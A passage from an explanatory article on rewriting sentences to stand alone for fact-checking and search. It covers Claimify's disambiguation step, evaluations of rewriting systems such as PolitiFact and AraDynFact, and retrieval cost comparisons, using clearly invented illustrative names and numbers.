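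2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear referent and for grammar that allows several readings. It then asks whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning after seeing the context. If not, the system labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it.
3. **Decomposition.** The model divides the remaining sentences into claims. It puts inferred information in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

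Readers would probably disagree about how to interpret the medal sentence, so Claimify should drop it. Claimify drops the whole sentence even if parts are clear, so a fact-checker who wants those parts has to recover them separately. The brackets would be useful in any rewriting system because they at least show readers which words to check, as in "[Elena Marsh] was buried in Graz."

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a similar rule in its prompt. The model may replace a pronoun or partial name only if the full form appears in the question or context, and must answer "Cannot be decontextualized" if several reasonable meanings remain. The pronoun tests suggest that a model may also follow such an instruction when it shouldn't.

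#### What Claimify's results cover

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify with GPT-4o on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o also judged the results, and found that 99.0% of Claimify's 12,406 claims followed from the source sentence and its context, compared with 99.2%, 96.6% and 89.1% for three other methods. The researchers checked 80 claims and disagreed with GPT-4o about five. A model that misreads a pronoun when extracting a claim might misread it again when checking, so the 99.0% is weaker evidence about difficult pronouns than about claims in general.

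They also proposed a way to test whether a claim has enough context. A model writes a second version with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence about each version separately. Missing context matters if adding it changes the verdict. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" might seem false because of his views on healthcare, although the source was about a podcast on electric vehicles. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, but a search would still find the right one.

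By this measure, about 80.5% of Claimify's claims had acceptable results, compared with 78% to 79% for the other methods. The differences were statistically significant except in one comparison with a method called VeriScore. However, a claim with the wrong name can pass this test. The fuller version of "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz" would still be about Marsh, so both versions would probably get the same verdict.

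None of these results measures how often Claimify notices an ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson leave the accuracy of that step to future work. Anyone relying on that step could sample both the sentences Claimify kept and those it dropped, and have people identify the referents in each sample.

### Rewriting in current systems

Systems from 2026 use language models to rewrite text on a large scale. *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,106 articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and used models to rewrite 49,718 sentences that contained links to evidence. *AraDynFact* (Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues, 2026) extracted about 10 million facts from Arabic Wikipedia, made them stand alone, shortened them, and turned them into questions for testing other models. If a rewrite in such a test names the wrong person, a model that knows the right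 answer loses a point.

At this scale, people can read only a sample of the rewrites. Sahitaj and colleagues report that two annotators read 100 of the PolitiFact rewrites by Qwen3-235B, the strongest model overall, and found no factual inconsistencies. That is encouraging, but the true rate of inconsistencies could still be as high as about 3%.

Their automatic measure is less useful for catching wrong names. For each rewrite it calculates

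E × (1 − O),

where E is the probability, according to another model, that the original sentence follows from the rewrite, and O is the share of the rewrite's words that were already in the original. "Ruth Adler was buried in Graz" and "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz" each repeat four of their six words from "She was buried in Graz", so O is 0.67 for both. If E is 0.9 for both, they both score 0.30. The measure compares two sentences without the paragraph, so it has no way to tell which woman is correct. Sahitaj and colleagues advise users to treat the rewrites as suggestions and compare them with the source.

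### What better search results can show

Search is a natural use for decontextualization, because short passages take little compute to process but often lack the words in a user's question. Choi and colleagues tested this with the 868,000 Wikipedia sentences they had prepared using T5-11B, comparing original sentences, rewritten sentences, paragraphs and 100-word windows.

They estimated the cost of processing a question with one passage as

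(question length + 1 + passage length)².

With a 9-token question, a 30-token sentence takes 1,600 units of computation and a 130-token window takes 19,600. The researchers added up these amounts, in order of the search results, until they reached a passage containing the answer. For each kind of passage, they then counted the questions whose total stayed within a given limit. Rewritten sentences did better than the originals and came close to 100-word windows with about a tenth of the computation.

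Choi and colleagues had put the page title in front of every passage, including the original sentences, so the gain must come from something else. The rewrites might add names from the paragraph or section titles, or they might just repeat the page title, since the search method gives more weight to repeated words. The result is evidence that rewriting can help even when the title is already attached. It doesn't show how much rewriting would help a system without titles, or which added words were responsible for the gain.

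It also doesn't show that the rewrites were true, because a passage counted as correct if it contained the answer's words. If the question is who founded the laboratory in Vienna and the answer is Ruth Adler, then "Ruth Adler received the city's science medal in 1931" would count as correct even if Marsh had received the medal.

A developer can separate the effects by testing four collections: original and rewritten sentences, each with and without titles. Suppose that within a fixed budget the search finds answers to these shares of questions (invented numbers):

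| | Without titles | With titles |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 40% | 52% |
| Rewritten sentences | 51% | 55% |

Rewriting adds 11 points without titles but only 3 with them. The developer could get most of the benefit by attaching the title to each original sentence for the search program, then showing users the paragraph.

The PolitiFact study has a related problem. Rewriting raised the average of 1/rank for the first relevant result from 0.43 to between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on the model. But the models had seen the claim that the article was checking, which was also the search query. A model could have improved the results by copying names from the claim into the rewrite, whether or not they belonged there. Rerunning the test with the claim hidden from the rewriting model would show how much of the gain remains.
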